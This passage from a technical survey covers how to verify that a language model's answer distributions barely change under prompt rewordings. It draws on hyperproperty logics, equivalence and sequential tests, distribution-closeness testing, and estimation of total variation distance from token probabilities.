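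Two groups independently extended hyperproperty logics to MDPs in 2020. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) adds quantifiers over schedulers to HyperPCTL, placed before the quantifiers over starting states. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) proposes PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic), which quantifies over schedulers and over the paths possible under each scheduler.

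One of their PHL examples is about two robots in a warehouse. Take any two joint plans in which the first robot makes the same moves. Its probability of being the only one to reach the goal may differ by at most ε between the plans, whatever the other robot does. A sycophancy requirement has the same form:

∀σ ∀σ′. (∀π:σ ∀π′:σ′. □(neutral(π) ↔ neutral(π′))) ⇒ ℙ(◇yes(σ)) − ℙ(◇yes(σ′)) ≤ ε

Here σ and σ′ are two users' strategies, π:σ is a path that can occur under σ, and □ means "at every step". The label "neutral" stands for the opinion-free part of a user's messages. If two users send the same neutral content, their probabilities of getting a "yes" must be within ε of each other. One inequality is enough for a yes-or-no question, because the quantifiers also cover the two strategies in the opposite order.

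This formula only restricts the model for users whose neutral messages follow a fixed script, because its condition compares every path under σ with every path under σ′. Suppose both users ask about the dose after a "yes" and about alternatives after a "no". A path with a "yes" under one strategy and a path with a "no" under the other then contain different questions, so the condition is false and the formula does not restrict the model.

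Dimitrova and colleagues also express differential privacy with slack δ, but they bound each response separately. Suppose one database leads to 100 equally likely responses, and a nearly identical one leads to 100 other equally likely responses. Each response has a probability of at most 0.01, so their formula holds with δ = 0.02 for any ratio, even though a single response reveals which database produced it. The definition of differential privacy excludes this case because it bounds every set of responses.

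The logics differ mainly in what their variables stand for and what arithmetic they allow:

| Logic | Variables stand for | Arithmetic on probabilities | Can bound TV by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL | starting states | +, −, × | one inequality per event |
| HyperPCTL with schedulers | schedulers and starting states | +, −, × | one inequality per event |
| PHL | schedulers and paths | +, multiplication by constants | one inequality per event |
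| HyperPCTL* | random paths | any elementary function | a sum of absolute differences |
| QHL | traces, with average, maximum and minimum | +, −, absolute value | a sum, or the guessing formula |

For a fixed pair of prompts, HyperPCTL seems the easiest to get right. QHL is more convenient when there are many answers, or when the tester wants to measure the distance, not only check whether it exceeds a limit.

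### Checking a formula exactly

Exact model checking decides whether a formula is true by calculation, without sampling. For HyperPCTL on a Markov chain, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm first builds the self-composition, in which each state is a tuple of the chain's states. The two-token example has 18 states, so the self-composition for a formula with two quantifiers has 18² = 324 pairs of states.

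The algorithm then works through the formula from the inside out and marks each pair with the parts of the formula that are true there. To find the probability of eventually reaching "today", it assigns 1 to pairs that already have the label and 0 to pairs that can never reach it. Every other pair gets the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, which gives a system of linear equations. In our example, the value is 0.80 after "Please" and 0.40 after "You", so it is 0.60 at the start of the first wording.

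Next, the algorithm compares the calculated probabilities as the formula prescribes. For ∀s′, it checks that the rest of the formula is true for every possible s′, and for ∃s′, that it is true for at least one. Once the algorithm has handled the last quantifier, the formula is true either everywhere or nowhere. With ε = 0.10, our specification is true, because the largest gap in the six inequalities is exactly 0.10.

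For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, but the chain for a language model is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion prefixes of two tokens and 10^2,500 of 500 tokens. Top-k sampling with k = 20 reduces the second number to about 10^650. Replies of up to five tokens are manageable at that setting, because there are about 3.4 million prefixes per prompt and the model has to compute next-token probabilities for only 168,421 of them. At ten tokens there are more than 10 trillion prefixes.

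Verification tools often shrink a chain by merging states that behave identically from then on. A language model almost never assigns exactly the same probabilities to the continuations of two different prefixes, so merging would shrink its chain very little.

More quantifiers can also make a formula harder to check. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that checking HyperPCTL is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses a two-state chain that never leaves its starting state, so choosing a state amounts to choosing "true" or "false", and a HyperPCTL formula can encode any logical puzzle with alternating quantifiers. Our specification has only two quantifiers, and each probability in it concerns a single run, so we can skip the self-composition and compute the two answer distributions separately.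 This is still difficult because of the number of texts.

Both 2020 papers prove that model checking with schedulers is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right verdict for every MDP and formula. Ábrahám and colleagues make their problem decidable by allowing only schedulers that use no randomness and no memory. With a single scheduler quantifier, the problem is then NP-complete in the number of states for ∃ and coNP-complete for ∀. This restriction can change the verdict. In one of their examples, a scheduler repeatedly chooses whether to leave a state. Without memory, it eventually leaves with probability either 0 or 1, even if it chooses at random. With memory, it can leave with probability one half by choosing at random on the first step and staying forever if it didn't leave then.

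The undecidability results do not apply to conversations with a length limit. Such a conversation has finitely many possible texts, and no state repeats, because each state contains the whole history. Every probability in the formula is then a polynomial in the probabilities with which the users choose their messages. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any quantified statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. The problem is therefore decidable, though the algorithm would take far too long to run on a chain of this size.

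None of these six papers applies its logic to a language model. Their examples include threads, password checkers, coin-tossing protocols, robots, cache memory and engine controllers. Several of these systems are too large to check exactly, so Wang and colleagues, like Ahmadian and Torfah, estimate the probabilities from sampled runs. This method requires only the ability to run the system, so it can also be used on a language model behind a chat interface.

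## How many samples does it take to check one pair of prompts?

A tester who can only run a model has to estimate the distance between its answer distributions from samples. For a yes-or-no question, a few hundred to a few thousand answers per prompt are usually enough to check whether that distance is within a tolerance of 0.10. The number needed rises steeply if the true distance is close to the tolerance, and it also grows with the number of possible answers.

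### When a test finds no difference

Most comparisons of two proportions use a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the two "yes" probabilities are equal, and the test rejects it only if the data count strongly against it. Failing to reject equality therefore doesn't show that the rewording had no effect.

Finding no significant difference between two small samples doesn't mean the distributions are the same, because a small sample can miss even a large difference. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.99 after one prompt and 0.52 after the other. With five answers per prompt, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, finds no significant difference 84% of the time. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could make a model more likely to pass by collecting fewer answers.

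With enough samples, the test has the opposite problem and rejects almost every pair. Acharyya and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test to their two prompts about R. A. Fisher. They repeated the comparison 100 times at each of several sample sizes, and also compared the undotted prompt with itself as a control. In large samples, the results for the pair were very different from those for the control. They estimated the probabilities of "yes" as 0.870 and 0.948 from 168,700 answers per prompt, but far fewer answers would have been enough to detect the difference.

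Write p and q for the two "yes" probabilities and n for the number of answers per prompt. The estimated gap then has a standard error (its typical random error) of √(v/n), where v = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or 0.162 for this pair. The usual test at the 5% level finds a difference when the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To make this happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

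n = 2.80² × v / gap² = 7.85 × 0.162 / 0.078² ≈ 210

With 50 answers per prompt, the test would miss the difference more than 70% of the time. With 210, it would usually detect the difference, but would show only that it isn't zero.

The paper words the second question in two ways, so the pair is weak evidence that dots alone can shift a model's output distribution by eight percentage points. This doesn't affect the sample sizes.

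### Making "too far apart" the null hypothesis

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the two probabilities differ by at least the tolerance ε, and the pair passes only if the data rule this out. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. A developer who collects too few samples therefore fails the test.

The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) traces to work by Schuirmann in the 1980s. The null hypothesis is p − q ≥ ε in one test and p − q ≤ −ε in the other, and each is tested at the 5% level. The pair of prompts passes if both null hypotheses are rejected. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for p − q lies entirely between −ε and ε.

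For the Fisher pair and a tolerance of 0.10, the distance that matters is no longer the gap of 0.078 but the 0.022 between the gap and the tolerance. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, and 80% power again adds 0.84, for a total of 2.49:

n = 2.49² × v / (ε − gap)² = 6.18 × 0.162 / 0.022² ≈ 2,100

Certifying that the difference is below 0.10 therefore takes about ten times as many answers as finding it. The tolerance has a large effect on the cost:

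| Tolerance | Answers per prompt to certify the Fisher pair |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 2,100 |
| 0.09 | 7,000 |
| 0.08 | 250,000 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, no number of samples should certify the pair, because the true gap is larger than that. About 1,300 answers per prompt would be enough to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the confidence interval contains the tolerance, the tester can't conclude either way and should report the result as undecided.

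Pairs that are well within the tolerance need far fewer samples to certify. If both prompts gave "yes" with probability 0.870, about 190 answers each would certify a tolerance of 0.10. A tolerance of 0.01 would take 100 times as many, since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. Sharing random seeds between the prompts also reduces the number of samples needed. For the Fisher pair, it lowers the variance to 0.072, so about 920 pairs of runs are enough for a tolerance of 0.10.

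Sampling this many answers is affordable if they are short. In an experiment on a whole set of rewordings, Acharyya and colleagues generated about 20 million answers for roughly $200. At that rate, 4,200 answers would cost about four cents. If the model reasoned at length and each answer cost ten cents, the same check would cost $420.

Some studies of language models already use TOST. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models English and Korean versions of logic puzzles and accepted a difference in accuracy of up to 10 percentage points. All 12 models in the comparison passed. For four of them, an ordinary test also detected a difference, of at most 4.8 points. The paper calls these four "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores on 62 questions, and also reported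 results for margins of 3 and 7.

Both studies compare averages over many questions. Switching the puzzles to Korean could make a model much more accurate on half of them and much less accurate on the other half without changing its average. A specification that covers each pair of prompts needs a test for each pair, with its own samples.

Readers may disagree about the right margin, so it is sensible to report several. A tester can also report the upper confidence limit on the size of the gap. For the Fisher pair, this limit was about 0.08 with 168,700 answers per prompt. A reader with a tolerance of 0.10 can accept the pair, and one with a tolerance of 0.05 can reject it because the lower limit is above 0.05.

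### Stopping early

It is hard to choose the number of samples because a tester doesn't know the true gap in advance. Testing after each batch of answers and stopping when the result is significant makes false positives more likely, because each test is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. If two prompts have equal probabilities, one test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, but testing after each of five equal batches does so about 14% of the time. Similarly, sampling until a pair passes an equivalence test raises the risk of wrongly declaring the prompts equivalent.

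One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose a tester runs two prompts with shared seeds and wants to show that the answers differ less than 5% of the time. The null hypothesis is that they differ at least 5% of the time. Rejecting it would also be evidence that the total variation distance (TV) is below 0.05, because TV is never larger than the disagreement rate.

An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the answers differ at least 5% of the time. The bettor's wealth grows by 2.5% each time the two answers match and shrinks by 47.5% each time they differ. If the answers differ exactly 5% of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. If they differ more often, the bettor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a bettor who starts with 1 unit and has no advantage has at most a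 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every pair of answers and, as soon as it reaches 20, conclude that the answers differ less than 5% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of error. If the answers differ 1% of the time, this takes about 170 pairs.

Without shared seeds, the tester can run two bets, one against p − q ≥ ε and one against p − q ≤ −ε. The smaller of the two fortunes measures the evidence that the gap is within the tolerance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* calls this procedure TOST-E. Alternatively, the tester can use the method in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) to construct confidence intervals for the difference between two proportions. The tester can pass the pair once the interval lies within the tolerance, or fail it once the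 interval lies outside. Because these intervals remain valid whenever the tester stops, they are wider than ordinary ones based on the same number of samples.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to monitor a model for changes after further training. They give the old and new versions the same prompts and score each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier rounds which scores are typical of each version and bets on the next ones. They divide the network's wealth by e^ε after each pair of scores, so the network has an advantage only if the versions differ by more than ε.

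The method needs few samples to detect a large change. On translation, it distinguished a Llama 3 model from a stronger multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 samples, even with a tolerance as large as the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. With zero tolerance, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when both sets of replies came from the same model.

However, this test cannot certify invariance, because its null hypothesis is that the distance is at most ε. If it raises no alarm, the versions may be close or the bettor may not have learned enough yet. The test's distance is the largest difference in average output that the network can produce, and it is smaller than TV because Richter and colleagues keep the outputs strictly between −½ and ½. An alarm at ε is therefore evidence that TV exceeds ε too, but a small network distance doesn't imply a small TV.

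How many samples early stopping saves depends on the pair. In *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions*, Fawzi, Garivier and colleagues (2022) study tests that decide whether two distributions are identical or more than ε apart. When there are few possible answers and the permitted error is very small, their sequential test needs on average at most a quarter of the samples that the best fixed-size test needs. It stops even sooner when the distributions are far apart, because the number of samples it needs is then inversely proportional to the square of the true distance. A pair at a TV of 0.47 takes about 1/22 as many samples as a pair at 0.10. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that when there are more possible answers, early stopping can reduce the worst-case number of samples only by a constant factor.

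### More than two answers

With three possible answers, TV is the largest change in the probability of any single answer. The tester can therefore run TOST on each answer and pass the pair only if all three tests succeed. The tester doesn't need the usual correction for running several tests. If the true TV is at least ε, some answer's probability has changed by at least ε, and that answer's test succeeds at most 5% of the time, so the pair also passes at most 5% of the time.

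The triage pair has a TV of exactly 0.10, so no number of samples can reliably certify it at a tolerance of 0.10. Certifying it at a tolerance of 0.12 takes about 7,600 answers per prompt. "Today" accounts for nearly all of this sample requirement because its probability changes most.

For longer lists, the same argument requires a test for every set of answers, but there is a shortcut. The tester can compute the TV between the observed frequencies and pass the pair if

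estimated TV + 1.16/√n ≤ ε

The added term is 1.645 times the largest standard error that any event's estimated gap can have. This rule falsely certifies a pair at most about 5% of the time, whatever the number of answers. But it can reject nearly every good pair, because the estimated TV is too high on average.

To see why, suppose a prompt has k equally likely answers and we compare two sets of n samples from that same prompt. Let X and Y be the number of times one particular answer appears in each set. Their difference averages zero and has a variance of about 2n/k. But the estimate uses the absolute difference |X − Y|, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. For a roughly normal variable with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which here gives √(2/π) × √(2n/k). Adding this up over k answers and dividing by 2n gives

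average estimated TV ≈ √(k/(πn))

With 100 answers and 1,000 samples in each set, this is √(100/3,142) ≈ 0.18. A prompt therefore appears to be 0.18 away from itself, although the true distance is zero. Reducing this error to 0.01 would take about 320,000 samples per set.

The error is smaller when a few answers dominate. For the first triage wording, 1,000 samples per set give an average self-distance of 0.02. If one of 100 answers has probability 0.90 and the others share the rest equally, the average is about 0.06. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how probability is spread across the answers as well as on how many answers there are.

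Subtracting the self-distance from the estimate does not recover the true TV. If half of 100 answers rise in probability from 0.009 to 0.011 and the other half fall from 0.011 to 0.009, the true TV is 0.10. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the average estimate is about 0.20, and subtracting the self-distance of 0.18 leaves about 0.02. If instead one of 100 equally likely answers gains 0.10, the true TV is the same, but the average estimate is about 0.23 and the corrected figure is about 0.05.

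For lists of moderate length, the simplest remedy is to draw more samples. If two prompts have the same 15 equally likely answers, the rule above passes them about 80% of the time at a tolerance of 0.10 with roughly 1,300 samples per prompt. Reaching the same pass rate takes roughly 5,000 samples per prompt with 100 answers and about 340,000 with 10,000 answers.

### Correcting for chance differences

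Computer scientists have developed tests that remove the effect of chance without estimating every answer's probability. Closeness testing means deciding from samples whether two unknown distributions are identical or at least ε apart. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) describes the first general method for which the number of samples needed grows more slowly than the number of possible answers.

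Subtracting the average disagreement within prompts from the disagreement between prompts gives (p − q)² for yes-or-no answers, where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under the two prompts. For k possible answers, it gives half the sum of the squared differences in probability. The number of samples needed to estimate this sum to a given accuracy does not depend on k.

But the sum can be tiny even when TV is large. If each prompt leads to 5,000 equally likely answers and the two prompts share none, TV is 1 but the subtraction gives 0.0002. Batu and colleagues therefore compare the observed frequencies of common answers directly and use the squared differences only for the rest.

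Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, replace this two-part method with one formula. For each answer that appears at least once, they compute

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

and add up the results. If the answer has the same probability after both prompts, each of its X + Y appearances is equally likely to come from either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The average of (X − Y)² is then exactly X + Y, so the numerator averages zero. An answer that appears 12 times after one prompt and 8 times after the other contributes (16 − 20)/20 = −0.2, while one that appears 15 and 5 times contributes (100 − 20)/20 = 4. Dividing by X + Y keeps the random variation in common answers from swamping the others. The test declares the distributions different if the total exceeds a constant times √n.

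Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, measure the self-distance instead of calculating it. They draw a second set of samples from each prompt, with counts X′ and Y′, and add up

|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|

over all answers. The first two terms compare the prompts with each other, and the last two compare each prompt with itself. If the distributions are identical, all four terms have the same average and the total averages zero.

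The cost follows from how large this total is when the distributions differ. Canonne and Sun (2022) give a simpler proof that, if TV is at least ε, the average of the total divided by n is at least a constant times the smallest of ε, ε²n/k and ε²√(n/k). One additional sample can change the total only slightly, so the random error, also divided by n, is about 1/√n. To detect the difference, n has to be large enough for the average to exceed this error. Comparing each of the three quantities with 1/√n shows that n must be of order 1/ε², k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2)/ε². The first of these is never larger than the last, so the cost is of order

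max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²)

Chan and colleagues had already proved that their own test achieves this cost and that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. (They measure distance without the factor of one half in TV, which only changes the constant.)

These results assume a fixed chance of error, often one third. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote can reduce that chance to δ, but it multiplies the number of samples by the logarithm of 1/δ. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that their test needs fewer samples. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million takes about 4.6 times as many samples with repetition, but only 1.7 to 2.1 times as many with their test when the list of answers is long. This matters for anyone who tests many pairs and wants few false verdicts overall.

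### Pairs that are close but not identical

If a closeness test passes two distributions, we can conclude that they are less than ε apart, subject to the permitted error. A pass in an equivalence test supports the same conclusion. But a closeness test is only guaranteed to pass pairs whose distributions are identical. If the distance is between zero and ε, the test can give either result, and with enough samples it will reject nearly every pair that isn't identical.

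Most pairs that a specification should accept lie in that range, so a specification with a positive tolerance needs tolerant testing. A tolerant test has to pass every pair at distance ε₁ or less and fail every pair at distance ε₂ or more, where ε₂ > ε₁. It can pass or fail the pairs in between. For example, a hospital could ask for a test that passes pairs at distance 0.05 or less and fails those at 0.10 or more.

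Tolerance greatly increases the number of samples needed when the list of answers is long. If ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, such as half, the number needed is of order k/(ε₂² log k). Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that this is the best possible rate. The table compares the three approaches for a distance of 0.10. It leaves out the unknown constant factors, so it shows how the number of samples grows for each approach, not how many a test would need in practice.

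| Possible answers | Closeness testing | Tolerant testing | Estimating both distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 220,000 | 7,200,000 | 100,000,000 |

When the number of possible answers rises from 100 to a million, the number of samples needed grows about 200-fold for closeness testing and more than 3,000-fold for tolerant testing.

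A small tolerance adds little to the number of samples needed. Canonne and colleagues show that the number of extra samples is, up to a logarithmic factor, k times the larger of ε₁/ε₂² and its square. With ε₂ at 0.10 and constants left out, ε₁ can reach about 0.03 for 100 possible answers before the extra term dominates, and about 0.01 for 10,000. Their test can be run without specifying ε₁ in advance, and more samples increase the range of distances at which it reliably passes a pair.

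A tester may want to estimate the distance between the two output distributions instead of getting a yes-or-no verdict. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that, with k possible outputs and n samples from each distribution, comparing observed frequencies gives a typical error of order √(k/n) in the worst case. The best possible method reduces this to √(k/(n ln n)). With 10,000 samples, ln n is about 9, so the best method does roughly as well as comparing frequencies would with 90,000.

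The improvement comes from using a different estimate for answers with similar counts after both prompts. If an answer is clearly more common after one prompt, the random errors in its estimated gap cancel on average, and the simple estimate works well. The upward bias comes from answers whose counts are close, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Jiao and colleagues replace the absolute value near that corner with a polynomial, a smooth curve whose value they can estimate without bias. They use half of the samples to decide which answers need the polynomial and the other half to compute the estimate.

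These methods matter most when there are thousands of possible answers. For three recommendations, or for 15 combinations of recommendation and hedging score, the simple rule with a few thousand samples seems better because it is easy to explain and its error guarantee has no unknown constants. Merging answers whose differences don't matter to the patient would save more samples than a more sophisticated test.

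### Whole texts

If a specification covers unrestricted text, every possible text is a separate answer. With top-k sampling at k = 20, there are 3.2 million texts of exactly five tokens. At a distance of 0.10 and with constants left out, closeness testing needs about 470,000 samples per prompt and tolerant testing about 21 million. At ten tokens, they need about 10 billion and 34 trillion. Each further token multiplies the number of samples by about 7 for closeness testing and nearly 20 for tolerant testing. For texts of 500 tokens, even closeness testing would need about 10^435 samples.

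This is because long texts almost never repeat. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 long replies to each prompt and all 2,000 are different. We would expect this whether the two distributions were identical or had no text in common, so a tester who checks only which texts are the same can't distinguish these cases from such a sample.

These bounds are for the hardest distributions over that many texts. Testing a model that gives one of a few short replies 99% of the time takes far fewer samples, because the tester can list those replies and group everything else under "other". For varied text, the tester needs to know more than whether two texts match. The tester can group the texts with an answer map, or use token probabilities to see how likely each text was after either prompt. A classifier that guesses from a reply which prompt produced it can also reveal a difference, but if it does no better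 than chance, a better classifier might still succeed.

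## How much cheaper is the check when token probabilities are visible?

If a model answers in one token, a tester who can read its token probabilities needs one run per prompt instead of hundreds or thousands of samples. The reduction is far larger for long texts. At 500 tokens, a closeness test that only checks which sampled texts match would need about 10^435 samples, while a tester with token probabilities can estimate the distance between the two output distributions to within 0.05 from 738 samples.

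### Answers of one token

A forward pass, a single run of the network over a text, gives a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers in its first token, one forward pass per prompt gives the whole answer distribution. For a pair like the two Fisher prompts, the tester reads off the probabilities 0.870 and 0.948 and subtracts. Those two forward passes replace the 2,100 sampled answers per prompt required for a tolerance of 0.10, or the 250,000 required for 0.08.

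*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same shortcut for benchmark scores, reading token probabilities instead of sampling answers. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Sampling each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Reading the probabilities cuts the single-sample variance by two thirds, and no amount of resampling can reduce it further. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes what the test measures. If the chances vary evenly between 1/3 and 1, switching to temperature 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

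The tester still has to apply the answer map. "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, so the tester must add their probabilities. The probabilities must also reflect the temperature and truncation that users get, but some interfaces return probabilities computed before those settings are applied. Others list only the most likely tokens. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.01 after each prompt, the tester knows the total variation distance (TV) to within 0.02, which is often good enough.

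### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons first, the probabilities of its final answer depend on what it has just written. Write z for a reasoning text and a for an answer. The probability of the answer is then an average over everything the model might have thought:

P(a) = Σ P(z) · P(a | z), summed over all reasoning texts z

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives this formula and points out that the result differs from the model's probability for the same answer without thinking, so a tester can't save money by skipping the reasoning. The tester can't list every reasoning text either, but can sample some, read the probability of each answer at the point where the reasoning ends, and average the results. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) similarly averages the support for each answer over several sampled lines of reasoning, though its purpose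 is to make the model favour the answers with the most support.

The average has the same expected value as a count of sampled answers, and it is less noisy. Let r be the probability of "yes" after one sampled line of reasoning, and p the average of r. The variance of a sampled yes-or-no answer splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r

Drawing the final token at random adds the average of r(1 − r) to the variance, and the tester can remove this term by reading r instead. Replacing the random draw with its probability is called Rao–Blackwellization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for training in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They reward a line of reasoning with the probability it gives to the correct answer, while the usual method samples an answer and scores it 1 or 0. If only one string counts as correct,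 their change keeps the expected training signal the same and never increases its variance.

Reading token probabilities helps most when the reasoning leaves the answer uncertain. For example, if two prompts both lead to "yes" with probability 0.7, certifying that they match within a tolerance of 0.10 takes about 360 sampled answers per prompt. If half of the reasoning texts leave "yes" at 0.6 and half at 0.8, reading the probabilities reduces this to about 17 samples. If each text leaves "yes" at either 0.98 or 0.02, it still takes about 330. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) finds that reasoning concentrates the output distribution on tasks with a fixed list of answers, so the reduction is probably closer to the second case for most reasoning models. But reading the probabilities adds almost no computation, since the model computes them anyway.

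The tester has to be careful about where to cut the text before adding a candidate answer. Zhou and colleagues ask for the answer inside a text tag, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may treat the tag's last character differently depending on what follows. Cutting after that character can give the model a token sequence it would not have produced itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut one character earlier, where standard tokenizers always have a boundary.

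### Why not compute the distance exactly?

For longer outputs, adding up |P(x) − Q(x)| over every possible text is infeasible, and an efficient exact shortcut is unlikely to exist. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that computing TV exactly is intractable even for product distributions, which are very simple language models whose tokens are all independent. #P is a class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. An efficient exact method for all language models would therefore give an efficient way to solve every problem in #P.

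Their proof uses TV to count how many sequences of heads and tails from n biased coins have probability exactly v. This is at least as hard as counting the subsets of a list of integers that multiply to a given number. The proof compares the coins with a distribution that gives each sequence probability v and puts any leftover probability elsewhere, so a sequence whose probability is exactly v adds nothing to the TV. It then adds one more coin to each side, with a probability of heads slightly above one half on one side and slightly below on the other. Each sequence that had probability v now adds the same small, known amount, and if the extra coins are close enough to fair, the contribution of every other sequence does not change. The increase in TV divided by that amount is the number of sequences with probability v.

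KL divergence and Hellinger distance avoid the problem because they can be calculated token by token. For TV, *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that the problem remains hard even if one of the distributions uses at most three different coins. It also shows that in sparse Bayesian networks, where each variable depends directly on only a few others, even approximating TV to within a given percentage is NP-hard.

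A specification rarely needs percentage accuracy. Checking a tolerance of 0.10 only requires knowing the TV distance to within a few hundredths, however small the distance is. *Linear Time Approximation of the TV Distance Between Product Distributions*, by Anand, Benford and Guo, describes this as relatively straightforward for independent tokens. The paper's method achieves percentage accuracy in time proportional to the size of the input, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the main algorithm from a single prompt. The algorithm generates a sequence from one of the two distributions, tracks the odds that it came from each, and adds up how much each new token is expected to improve a guess about the source. These sums would also have the right average for a language model, but the proof that they vary little relies on independence.

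*On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Feng, Liu and Liu, 2023) gives a method that uses no randomness and also covers Markov chains. But its running time grows with the square of the number of states, and for a language model every unfinished text is a state.

In *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues prove that the distance between Ising models, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets, is hard even to estimate unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The distance between language models is easier to estimate because we can both draw a text from a model and calculate its probability.

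### The likelihood-ratio estimator

Let P and Q now be the distributions over whole texts after the two prompts. TV is the total amount by which P exceeds Q, and we can rewrite it as an average over texts drawn from P:

TV(P, Q) = Σ max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) = Σ P(x) · max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

The tester samples texts after the first prompt and calculates each text's probability after the first prompt, P(x), and after the second, Q(x). Each text scores 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or zero if that is negative, and the average score estimates TV. The probabilities of long texts are tiny, so the tester adds up log-probabilities and exponentiates the difference. If we treat the three triage answers as texts, "today" scores 1 − 0.50/0.60 = 0.167 and the other two score zero. "Today" comes up 60% of the time, so the average is 0.10, which is the true TV.

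Price and colleagues adapt this estimator from a 2014 paper by Canonne and Rubinfeld. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, gives the number of texts needed for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 738 texts. This number doesn't depend on the length of the texts, though longer texts take more computation to generate and score.

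The real error is often much smaller than the guaranteed worst-case bound. In the text of 500 two-way choices where a rewording moves each probability from 0.500 to 0.502, the total variation distance (TV) is about 0.04. Estimating it from 738 texts gives a standard error of about 0.002. Runs with shared random numbers could not certify this pair.

The ratios can also help when the specification covers only the answer in each text. To estimate the change in the probability of "today", the tester averages 1 − Q(x)/P(x) over the sampled texts, counting zero for every text with another answer. This works if every text possible after the second prompt is also possible after the first. In the example with 0.500 and 0.502, the variance is below 0.01. Comparing independently sampled answers has a variance of 0.42 if the answer has probability 0.7, so using the ratios reduces the number of samples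 needed by at least 98%. But when the two text distributions are far apart, a few rare texts with enormous ratios can dominate the average. If each choice moves from 0.50 to 0.60, the variance can reach hundreds of millions, and the tester should count answers instead.

### What weaker access costs

A July 2026 paper by Price and colleagues works out how the number of queries needed depends on what the tester can see. In each query, the tester chooses a prefix and gets information about the next token. With logit access, a query returns the exact probabilities of all the next tokens. With noisy access, those probabilities have a relative error of typical size σ. With sample access, a query returns one randomly drawn token. Below, n is the length of the text, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, and ε is the permitted error. The bounds leave out constants and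 logarithms, and the examples use n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.02.

| Access | Queries that are enough | Queries that any method needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Sampled tokens | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 4 million to 2 billion |

The noisy case includes the other two. Exact probabilities have σ = 0. A sampled token amounts to a very noisy reading that gives that token probability 1 and the rest 0, with a relative variance of at most K − 1. An earlier algorithm for sampled tokens, by Meel, Kumar and Pote, needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. For Qwen's 151,643 tokens, that is about 6 × 10^19 queries in the same example.

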